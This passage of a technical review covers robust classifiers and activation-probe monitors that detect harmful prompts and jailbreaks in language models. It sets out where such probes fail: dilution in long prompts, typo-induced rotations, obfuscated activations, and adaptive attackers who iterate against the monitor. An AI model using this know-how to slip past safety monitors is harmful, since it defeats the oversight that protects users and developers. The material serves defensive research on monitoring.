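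The tests with larger budgets give another reason for doubt. Averaged over L∞ budgets from zero to roughly 32/255, accuracy under PGD was 56%, only slightly below the 59% at 8/255. An attack with four times the usual budget should fool most classifiers on nearly every image. PGD probably missed changes that would have fooled the classifier, which is a sign of gradient masking.

Bashivan and colleagues also tried penalising the distance between clean and attacked features directly, as a simpler alternative to the discriminator. On handwritten digits, this gave about 80% robust accuracy and carried over poorly to other attacks. However, variation regularisation uses a similar penalty, and it improved accuracy under new attacks when Dai and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack. It is therefore uncertain whether the discriminator works better than a direct penalty.

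### Letting the classifier reject inputs

A classifier could send an uncertain input to a person or a slower model instead of labeling it. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains a network to give lower confidence as an attack's changes to the input get larger, so that the classifier can reject attacked inputs whose confidence falls below a threshold.

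The training attack looks for the change that gives the highest confidence in any wrong label. The developer then trains the network on a target that mixes the true label with a uniform guess over all K classes:

target = r · (true label) + (1 − r) · (1/K for every class), with r = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))^p

With ten classes and p = 1, an unattacked image has the usual target of 100% for the true class. When the perturbation is half the maximum allowed size, the target is 55% for the true class and 5% for each of the others. At the maximum size, it is 10% for every class. With a larger p, the target confidence in the true class falls at smaller perturbations.

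Standard adversarial training does not constrain how a network responds to changes larger than ε. A network that has learned to become less certain as an image moves further from the clean original may remain uncertain beyond ε, so it can reject a larger attack without having to classify it correctly. According to Dai and colleagues, the method aims to extend robustness from L∞ training to stronger attacks, including those with larger norms. These attacks differ from those used in training only in their budget or norm. The objective does not force the network to become uncertain about a new kind of attack, such as a warped image.

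Rejection also changes what robust accuracy means. Suppose a classifier gets 30 of 100 attacked inputs right, rejects 60 and mislabels 10. Only 10 attacks succeed, but the system must handle the 60 rejected inputs another way. It must also handle any ordinary inputs the classifier rejects, and these may outnumber the attacks.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), which develops adversarial training for classifiers that can reject inputs, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Under AutoAttack, TRADES had slightly higher accuracy than standard adversarial training, 52.9% against 51.6%. But its average error rate over all rejection thresholds was also higher, 17.1% against 15.4%. A developer whose classifier will reject inputs could therefore choose the wrong method by looking only at robust accuracy.

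For standard adversarial training, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 97.5% of pairs under AutoAttack, compared with 86.8% on clean images. But AutoAttack is designed only to change the label, while an adaptive attacker would look for changes that make the classifier confident in a wrong label. A confidence threshold therefore needs an adaptive test, as Moayeri and Feizi's detector did. AutoAttack is new here only in its algorithm. The paper also tests common corruptions, which are new kinds of change but not deliberate attacks.

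A system can also use signals other than confidence. *Learning to Verify* (2026) describes classifiers with a second output that determines whether to reject an input, and systems that compare how different models behave on the same input.

### Adding attacks as they appear

A developer can also accept that new attacks will succeed for a while and plan to update the classifier quickly. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues define this goal with two error limits. The classifier must meet a strict limit against attacks known for some time and a looser one during a grace period after a new attack appears. Their method, continual robust training, trains the classifier on the known attacks for 100 epochs, then fine-tunes it for 10 epochs whenever another attack appears.

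Fine-tuning can make a network forget. A CIFAR-10 network trained on L2 attacks had 69.7% accuracy against them. After fine-tuning on warping alone, that fell to 45.5%. To reduce forgetting, the method adds a penalty on how far an attack can move the logits from their clean values:

λ · max over z′ ∈ S(z) of ‖f(z′) − f(z)‖₂

where f gives the logits. Variation regularisation measures the distance between two attacked versions, which is at most twice this one. With the penalty, L2 accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

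Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues also prove a bound for any two attacks, even if neither attack's set of allowed perturbations contains the other's. Apart from a term for the limited sample, the difference between the average losses under the two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of how far each can move the logits. The developer can reduce how far the known attack moves them, but doesn't know how far a new attack can, so the bound doesn't guarantee robustness to the new attack.

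In the main experiment, the developer learned of L2 attacks first, then warping, then L∞ attacks and finally colour shifts. The table shows accuracy under each attack, including those not yet used in training. After the first stage, most networks trained on one known attack per batch, and attacks that were causing more errors were chosen more often.

| Known attacks | Method | L2 | Warping | L∞ | Colour | Union of four | Hours for this stage |
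|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | no penalty | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% | 44.9% | 1.2% | 8.7 |
| L2 | penalty | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% | 17.2 |
| L2, warping | no penalty | 57.9% | 54.3% | 14.4% | 51.1% | 13.8% | 2.4 |
| L2, warping | penalty | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 15.3% | 3.5 |
| All four | no penalty | 68.8% | 44.8% | 36.0% | 68.1% | 29.4% | 2.3 |
| All four | penalty | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% | 3.4 |
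| All four | worst-case loss, no penalty | 66.2% | 57.5% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 36.0% | 8.5 |

Warping and colour shifts are new kinds of attack for a network trained on L2 attacks. The penalty raised accuracy against warping from 2.1% to 48.2% before the network had trained on any warped images. With the penalty, the network's union accuracy was 31.3%, slightly higher than that of the network trained from the start on the average loss over all four attacks.

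This result, obtained with λ = 1, depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. In a separate test with λ = 0.5, accuracy under warping was only 17.4%, and a developer who had never heard of warping couldn't have known that the larger value was better. Learning one attack also weakened protection against another that was still unknown. After the penalised network in the table learned warping, its L∞ accuracy fell from 34.0% to 15.4%.

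Once all four attacks were known, the penalty was no longer clearly the best choice. Repeated fine-tuning on the worst-case loss without the penalty gave slightly higher union accuracy in the same total time, about 27 hours. But its last update took 8.5 hours, compared with 3.4 hours with the penalty, which matters if attackers are already using the new attack. Training from scratch on the worst-case loss gave the highest union accuracy, 37.4%, but took 61 hours. Training from scratch also did better than the penalised updates on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

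A broader test added the eight attacks from the newer version of ImageNet-UA, for 12 in total. With training on L2 attacks alone, the penalty (λ = 0.5) raised accuracy from 15.0% to 22.5% under Pixel and from 24.6% to 28.7% under Snow, but slightly reduced it under Kaleidoscope. Union accuracy over all 12 attacks rose from 0.1% to 5.9%.

Random noise worked about as well as the optimised attack in the penalty. After L∞ training, the noise penalty raised union accuracy from 1.3% to 8.4%, the highest in the comparison, but lowered accuracy under the L∞ attack from 51.0% to 40.6%. Noise often reduced union accuracy during fine-tuning, so it is a good way to save computation only in the first stage of training.

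## Probes on language-model activations

Like a head on a frozen image encoder, a probe can use only the information in the extractor's output. But a language model computes activations for every token at every layer, so the developer can choose which ones the probe uses and how to combine them into one score. In several published tests, these choices mattered more than adding attacks to the training data.

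### From activations to a decision

The first choice in building a probe is which layers to read. Linear probes in *NeuroBreak* (2025) recognised harmful prompts with 76% accuracy in early layers and up to 93% in later ones, because early layers contain little information about meaning. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Anthropic's Claude models that joins the activations from all layers into one vector. About 1.4% of recorded jailbreaks got past it, and probes on fewer layers did worse.

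The second choice is which tokens' activations to read. In these models, each activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole message. Many probes read just that one. Others score every token and pool the scores, which also lets a monitor follow the model's reply as the model writes it.

A threshold then turns the score into a decision. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold for their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are much rarer than ordinary prompts. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset did not suit another, and that probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful.

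Many systems use two thresholds, t₁ and t₂, and send uncertain cases to a larger classifier:

- score at or below t₁: allow
- score between t₁ and t₂: ask the larger classifier
- score at or above t₂: block

When Kramár and colleagues sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probe and Flash together made fewer errors than either did alone, though the error bars are wide. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) also uses a middle band of probe scores, to select customers' training data for review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that checks the company's own models for misbehaviour, first with activation probes and then with a model-based reviewer.

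Probes suit the first stage because they take almost no compute to run. Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. But an attack that scores below the threshold t₁ never reaches the larger classifier, so the system can't be more robust than its probe.

### Pooling and long prompts

Suppose a prompt has 10,000 tokens, of which 50 belong to a harmful request and score +4, while the rest score −1. The mean is −0.975, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. A probe that takes the maximum score would catch the request, but it causes false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million crosses the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of causing a false alarm.

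Attention pooling is a compromise in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token. It also weakens as prompts get longer. If each token of a harmful request gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, a 50-token request receives 89% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but less than 1% in a prompt of 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues therefore take the attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and use the highest average. A short harmful request can fill a window even in a long prompt, and a single odd token has less influence than it would if the probe took the maximum over individual tokens. The table compares this probe with others and with a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first five rows give the percentage of harmful prompts missed, and the last two give the percentage of benign prompts flagged.

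| Test data | In training? | Mean | Attention | Maximum | Windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | yes | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks over several turns | yes | 63.3 | 35.9 | 2.7 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks in long prompts | no | 99.1 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Known jailbreaks | no | 70.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Automated red teaming | no | 47.6 | 43.4 | 3.9 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
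| Benign long prompts | no | 0.5 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Benign security conversations | yes | 8.2 | 3.3 | 70.5 | 11.5 | 19.7 |

Switching from attention pooling over the whole prompt to pooling over windows cut the share of missed long attacks from 87.9% to 3.0%, even though no long prompts were used for training or for choosing the threshold. Max pooling caught almost every attack but flagged 44% of benign long prompts, which would make it useless in practice.

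Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem. The probe missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory.

Training on a kind of attack didn't guarantee good detection. The window probe missed 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns, although its training data included such attacks. It missed only 2.4% of known jailbreaks, which it hadn't trained on. Its overall weighted error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash. Kramár and colleagues report an error of 2.50% for a close variant of the probe, also higher than Flash's, although they write that this variant outperforms all the language models.

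The red-teaming test was mild, since Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request only once and got no feedback on the result. The window probe still missed 42.5% of the rewritten requests. Kramár and colleagues' probes work much better on long inputs, but they acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, so robustness to an attacker who works against the probe remains largely unsolved.

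### The softmax-weighted loss

Cunningham and colleagues' probe scores a conversation continuously and can stop the model partway through a reply, but its training labels apply only to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same sentences and only one later turns harmful, an ordinary loss would train the probe to give the shared opening a 50% chance of harm, even though the opening is harmless.

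To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over the last 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score sₜ at each token t. They then weight each token's loss by that score:

loss = Σₜ wₜ · ℓ(y, sₜ), with wₜ = exp(sₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

Here y is the label of the exchange, ℓ is the ordinary logistic loss and τ controls how sharply the weights favour high scores. They used τ = 1, so in an exchange with smoothed scores of −3, −2 and +4, the last token gets 99.7% of the weight.

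| True label | Average loss | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.73 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 1.40 | 4.00 |

If the exchange is harmful, one high score is enough for the probe to catch it, and the weighted loss barely penalises the low scores before it. If the exchange is harmless, the same high score would wrongly block the reply, and the weighted loss is nearly three times the average loss. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of jailbreaks that got past the probe, and using both worked best.

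For harmless exchanges, this comes close to training on the worst token. It resembles adversarial training, except that it searches only the positions in a recorded text and doesn't look for changes to the text that would fool the probe.

### Pairing a probe with a text classifier

Combining two monitors helps most when they miss different attacks. Suppose each misses 5% of attacks, and the system blocks whatever either one flags. The system still misses 5% if both miss the same attacks, but only 0.25% if their misses are independent.

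Cunningham and colleagues combined their probe with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model they had fine-tuned to classify the text of an exchange. They averaged the two scores instead of blocking whenever either was high. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the pair let through far fewer attacks than either classifier alone. It also did better than a pair of text classifiers, which costs more to run. The scores of the probe and the text classifier were less correlated than those of the two text classifiers, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. This fits the idea that activations contain signals that a separate model doesn't get from the text. Cunningham and colleagues chose the averaging weights on the test data, but equal weights did almost as well, so this probably had little effect on the result.

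In the final system, the probe runs on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier. Over a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. It used roughly a fortieth as much computation as an earlier design that ran a text classifier on all traffic.

### Ordinary typos

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how ordinary typing mistakes, made with no intent to evade detection, affect a linear probe trained on 29 public datasets to recognise malicious prompts. The probe read the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message. They made an average of 3.3 small edits to each test message, such as a mistyped letter, a misplaced capital or a different final punctuation mark. In a separate check with three language models, a judge model found that the models interpreted the edited request the same way as the original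 in 95% of cases.

The edits cut detection from 97.4% to 85.4% with the threshold set to flag 1% of benign prompts. AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a developer looking only at AUC would have missed most of the drop in detection. Moving the threshold couldn't restore the original performance. Using a larger head didn't help either, as a neural network reading the same token lost 12.5 points.

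Typos do damage by rotating the activations. At its own token, a typo rotated the activation by 43° to 56° on average and left its length about the same. Ten tokens later, less than 15% of the rotation remained. A rotation by an angle θ moves a vector by 2·sin(θ/2) times its length, so 45° moves it by 77% of its length and 7° by 12%. A linear probe's score can change by at most this distance times ‖w‖₂. A probe that reads the end of a message is therefore most exposed to typos near the end.

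David and colleagues compared two remedies. The first was to retrain the probe on messages with random combinations of similar edits. The second was to add about 30 tokens of fixed text after the user's message, retrain the probe on the activations at the last of these tokens, and discard the extra text before the model replied. The second probe's training data contained no typos. The table shows detection rates at the same 1% false positive rate.

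| Probe | Clean messages | Messages with typos | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 |
| Retrained on edited messages | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 |
| Reads after the added text | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 |

Retraining the probe on edited messages doesn't change the activations, so typos still shift them just as far. The head has to find a boundary that works for both the original and the shifted vectors. If every typo shifts activations along a direction that also helps identify attacks, a linear head has to give up some of that information or some stability. The retrained probe still lost up to 4 points on individual kinds of edit that it had trained on.

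Reading the activations a few tokens later shrinks the displacement before it reaches the head. This effectively makes the perturbation set smaller for any edit whose effect fades with distance, including edits the developer never thought of. A robust encoder helps image classifiers in a similar way. The added text shrinks the displacement without retraining the language model, and it takes less than 4 milliseconds for a single request.

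Reading from the new position also raised detection on clean messages, from 97.4% to 99.3%, so better handling of typos explains only part of the gain. David and colleagues suggest that the fixed text also reduces other irrelevant variation.

Pooling also avoids reading the probe at a single vulnerable token, but how well this works depends on where the typos are. The table shows how many points detection drops for edits near the end of a message and for typos in every second word.

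| Probe | Edits near the end | Typos throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, mean over all tokens | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Maximum over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging over the whole message dilutes the effect of a few bad tokens but not of many, while attention and the maximum can favour tokens that the typos didn't change. The 0.6-point loss for the added text comes from edits near the end, where fading with distance helps most.

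Unfamiliar data reduced detection much more than typos did. When David and colleagues held out whole datasets, as in Fomin's study, the last-token probe caught 38.9% of malicious prompts at the same false positive rate, even without typos. Reading activations after the added text raised this to 47.2%. Both figures come from the seven held-out datasets that contain both malicious and benign prompts.

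Two other changes to the extraction have helped with new data, though neither result involves an attacker. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends prompted probing because it generalises well and needs few examples. This method gives the model a description of the monitoring task before the probe reads its activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activation relative to a set of reference points, called anchors. This raised AUC from 0.630 to 0.753 when the probes moved from one set of maths problems to another.

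### Varied attack data and worst-case search

Probe developers mostly collect or generate many kinds of harmful and harmless text, and hope the probe learns what the harmful kinds have in common. This can work well on ordinary traffic. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes trained only on synthetic conversations reached a mean AUC above 0.91 on real datasets from other sources. But developers don't choose their training examples to exploit the current probe's weaknesses. In the experiments on raw-byte malware detectors, training on random edits gave far less protection than training on edits chosen to fool the detector.

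Adversarial training in activation space would search for those weaknesses directly. The search is fast because it doesn't require rewriting prompts. A linear probe on one token needs no search, because its worst case has an exact formula.

Choosing the perturbation budget is the hard part, because David and colleagues' measurements suggest that no single distance would work well. A typo rotates the activation at its own token by 43° to 56°, while the activations of two different prompts, measured at the last token, are only 34.6° apart on average. The comparison is rough because the positions differ, but a budget large enough to include a typo at the token where the probe reads would probably also include the activations of unrelated prompts, some of them harmless. The probe would then have to give the same activations both labels. A much smaller budget would avoid this but exclude the typo.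 A useful perturbation set would have to follow the directions in which real edits move the activations, much as constraints do for malware features.

*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) directly tests adversarial training for harmfulness probes and concludes that it does not easily produce robust monitors. The final probes recognised all the earlier attacks, but new attacks still succeeded. The commercial antivirus component showed the same pattern in its early rounds but later became robust. This may be because its attacker could edit a report only in ways on a fixed list, while an attacker who can write any prompt has many more options.

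### Locating harm in long conversations

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. Beam can act as an agent, running commands and using software tools, so one conversation may mix legitimate work with an attack. The probe is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters. It reads the activations of one layer and updates a running state at every token, so each score also reflects earlier tokens.

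Alfano and colleagues split conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language-model judge label more than a million training chunks as harmful or harmless. They compared the probe with Kimi K3, a general language model prompted to rate each chunk's text. They set the threshold for each to flag at most 5% of benign conversations in the validation data. The last two rows of the table come from a separate set of isolated requests.

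| | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Benign chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Benign conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Isolated harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated benign requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The probe's 20-point lead was in locating harm within a conversation. The two were nearly equal at recognising that a conversation contained harm. The probe also flagged more benign chunks, mostly in harmful conversations. It flagged 21% of the benign chunks in those conversations, compared with 0.8% of chunks in wholly benign ones. Alfano and colleagues inspected these false alarms and found that many appeared to contain harm the judge had missed.

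The comparison gives the probe one advantage, because the same judge labelled both its training data and the test data. The probe could learn that judge's particular criteria, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. On isolated requests, which differ more from the training data, all three text classifiers did better than the probe at low false positive rates.

Labelling each chunk of a conversation made a network much better at locating harm. In a matched experiment, Alfano and colleagues trained the same network once with a label for each chunk and once with a single label for each conversation. They scored both with a version of AUC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%, where guessing gives 0.5. For harmful requests, the network scored 0.900 with chunk labels and 0.641 with conversation labels. For whole conversations, it scored slightly lower with chunk labels (0.947) than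 with conversation labels (0.958).

More data also kept helping, with no clear plateau at a million chunks. At the same threshold, the probe's false positive rate was 2.5% on synthetic conversations and 6.9% on conversations from actual use.

### Replayed attacks and live attackers

Alfano and colleagues also ran the probe over recorded conversations in which Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, had attacked Beam without the probe. Shade had succeeded in 8.27% of attempts. The probe flagged most of these successes, and only 0.56% of all attempts were both successful and unflagged. The attacks may not have been entirely new to the probe, because its training data included other conversations supplied by Gray Swan.

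A replay of this kind measures how well the probe recognises attacks designed for a different target. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) calls an attack adaptive only if the attacker used a monitor's output while creating it, whether from the real monitor or a substitute of the same design. Shade received no feedback from the probe, so it could not select for attacks that the probe would miss. An attacker who can tell which attempts get past the probe will keep those and build on them.

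The probe flagged about 93% of the successful attacks, but an attacker who tries repeatedly is more likely to get one past it. If the probe had the same 93% chance of catching each new successful attack, independently of the others, an attacker with ten different ones would have a 52% chance of getting at least one through, and an attacker with thirty would have an 89% chance. In Alfano and colleagues' data, Shade pursued 88 kinds of harmful behaviour, and the probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of them. Shade was not trying to avoid the probe, so replaying its attacks can't give an upper limit on the success of an attacker who is.

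*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives the same warning about its own results, because its attacks were not adapted to the defence. Determined attackers have defeated the usual kinds of activation monitors.

Cunningham and colleagues came closer to an adaptive test by paying people to attack the complete system of probe and text classifier. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the participants found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. None found an attack that worked on all eight. An earlier two-stage system with no probe had five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one is no evidence that the newer system is more robust. It does suggest that the newer system,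 which is much cheaper, isn't dramatically worse.

The paid participants were also not the strongest attackers. They found no attack on the earlier system that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found one, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no such attack on the system with the probe.
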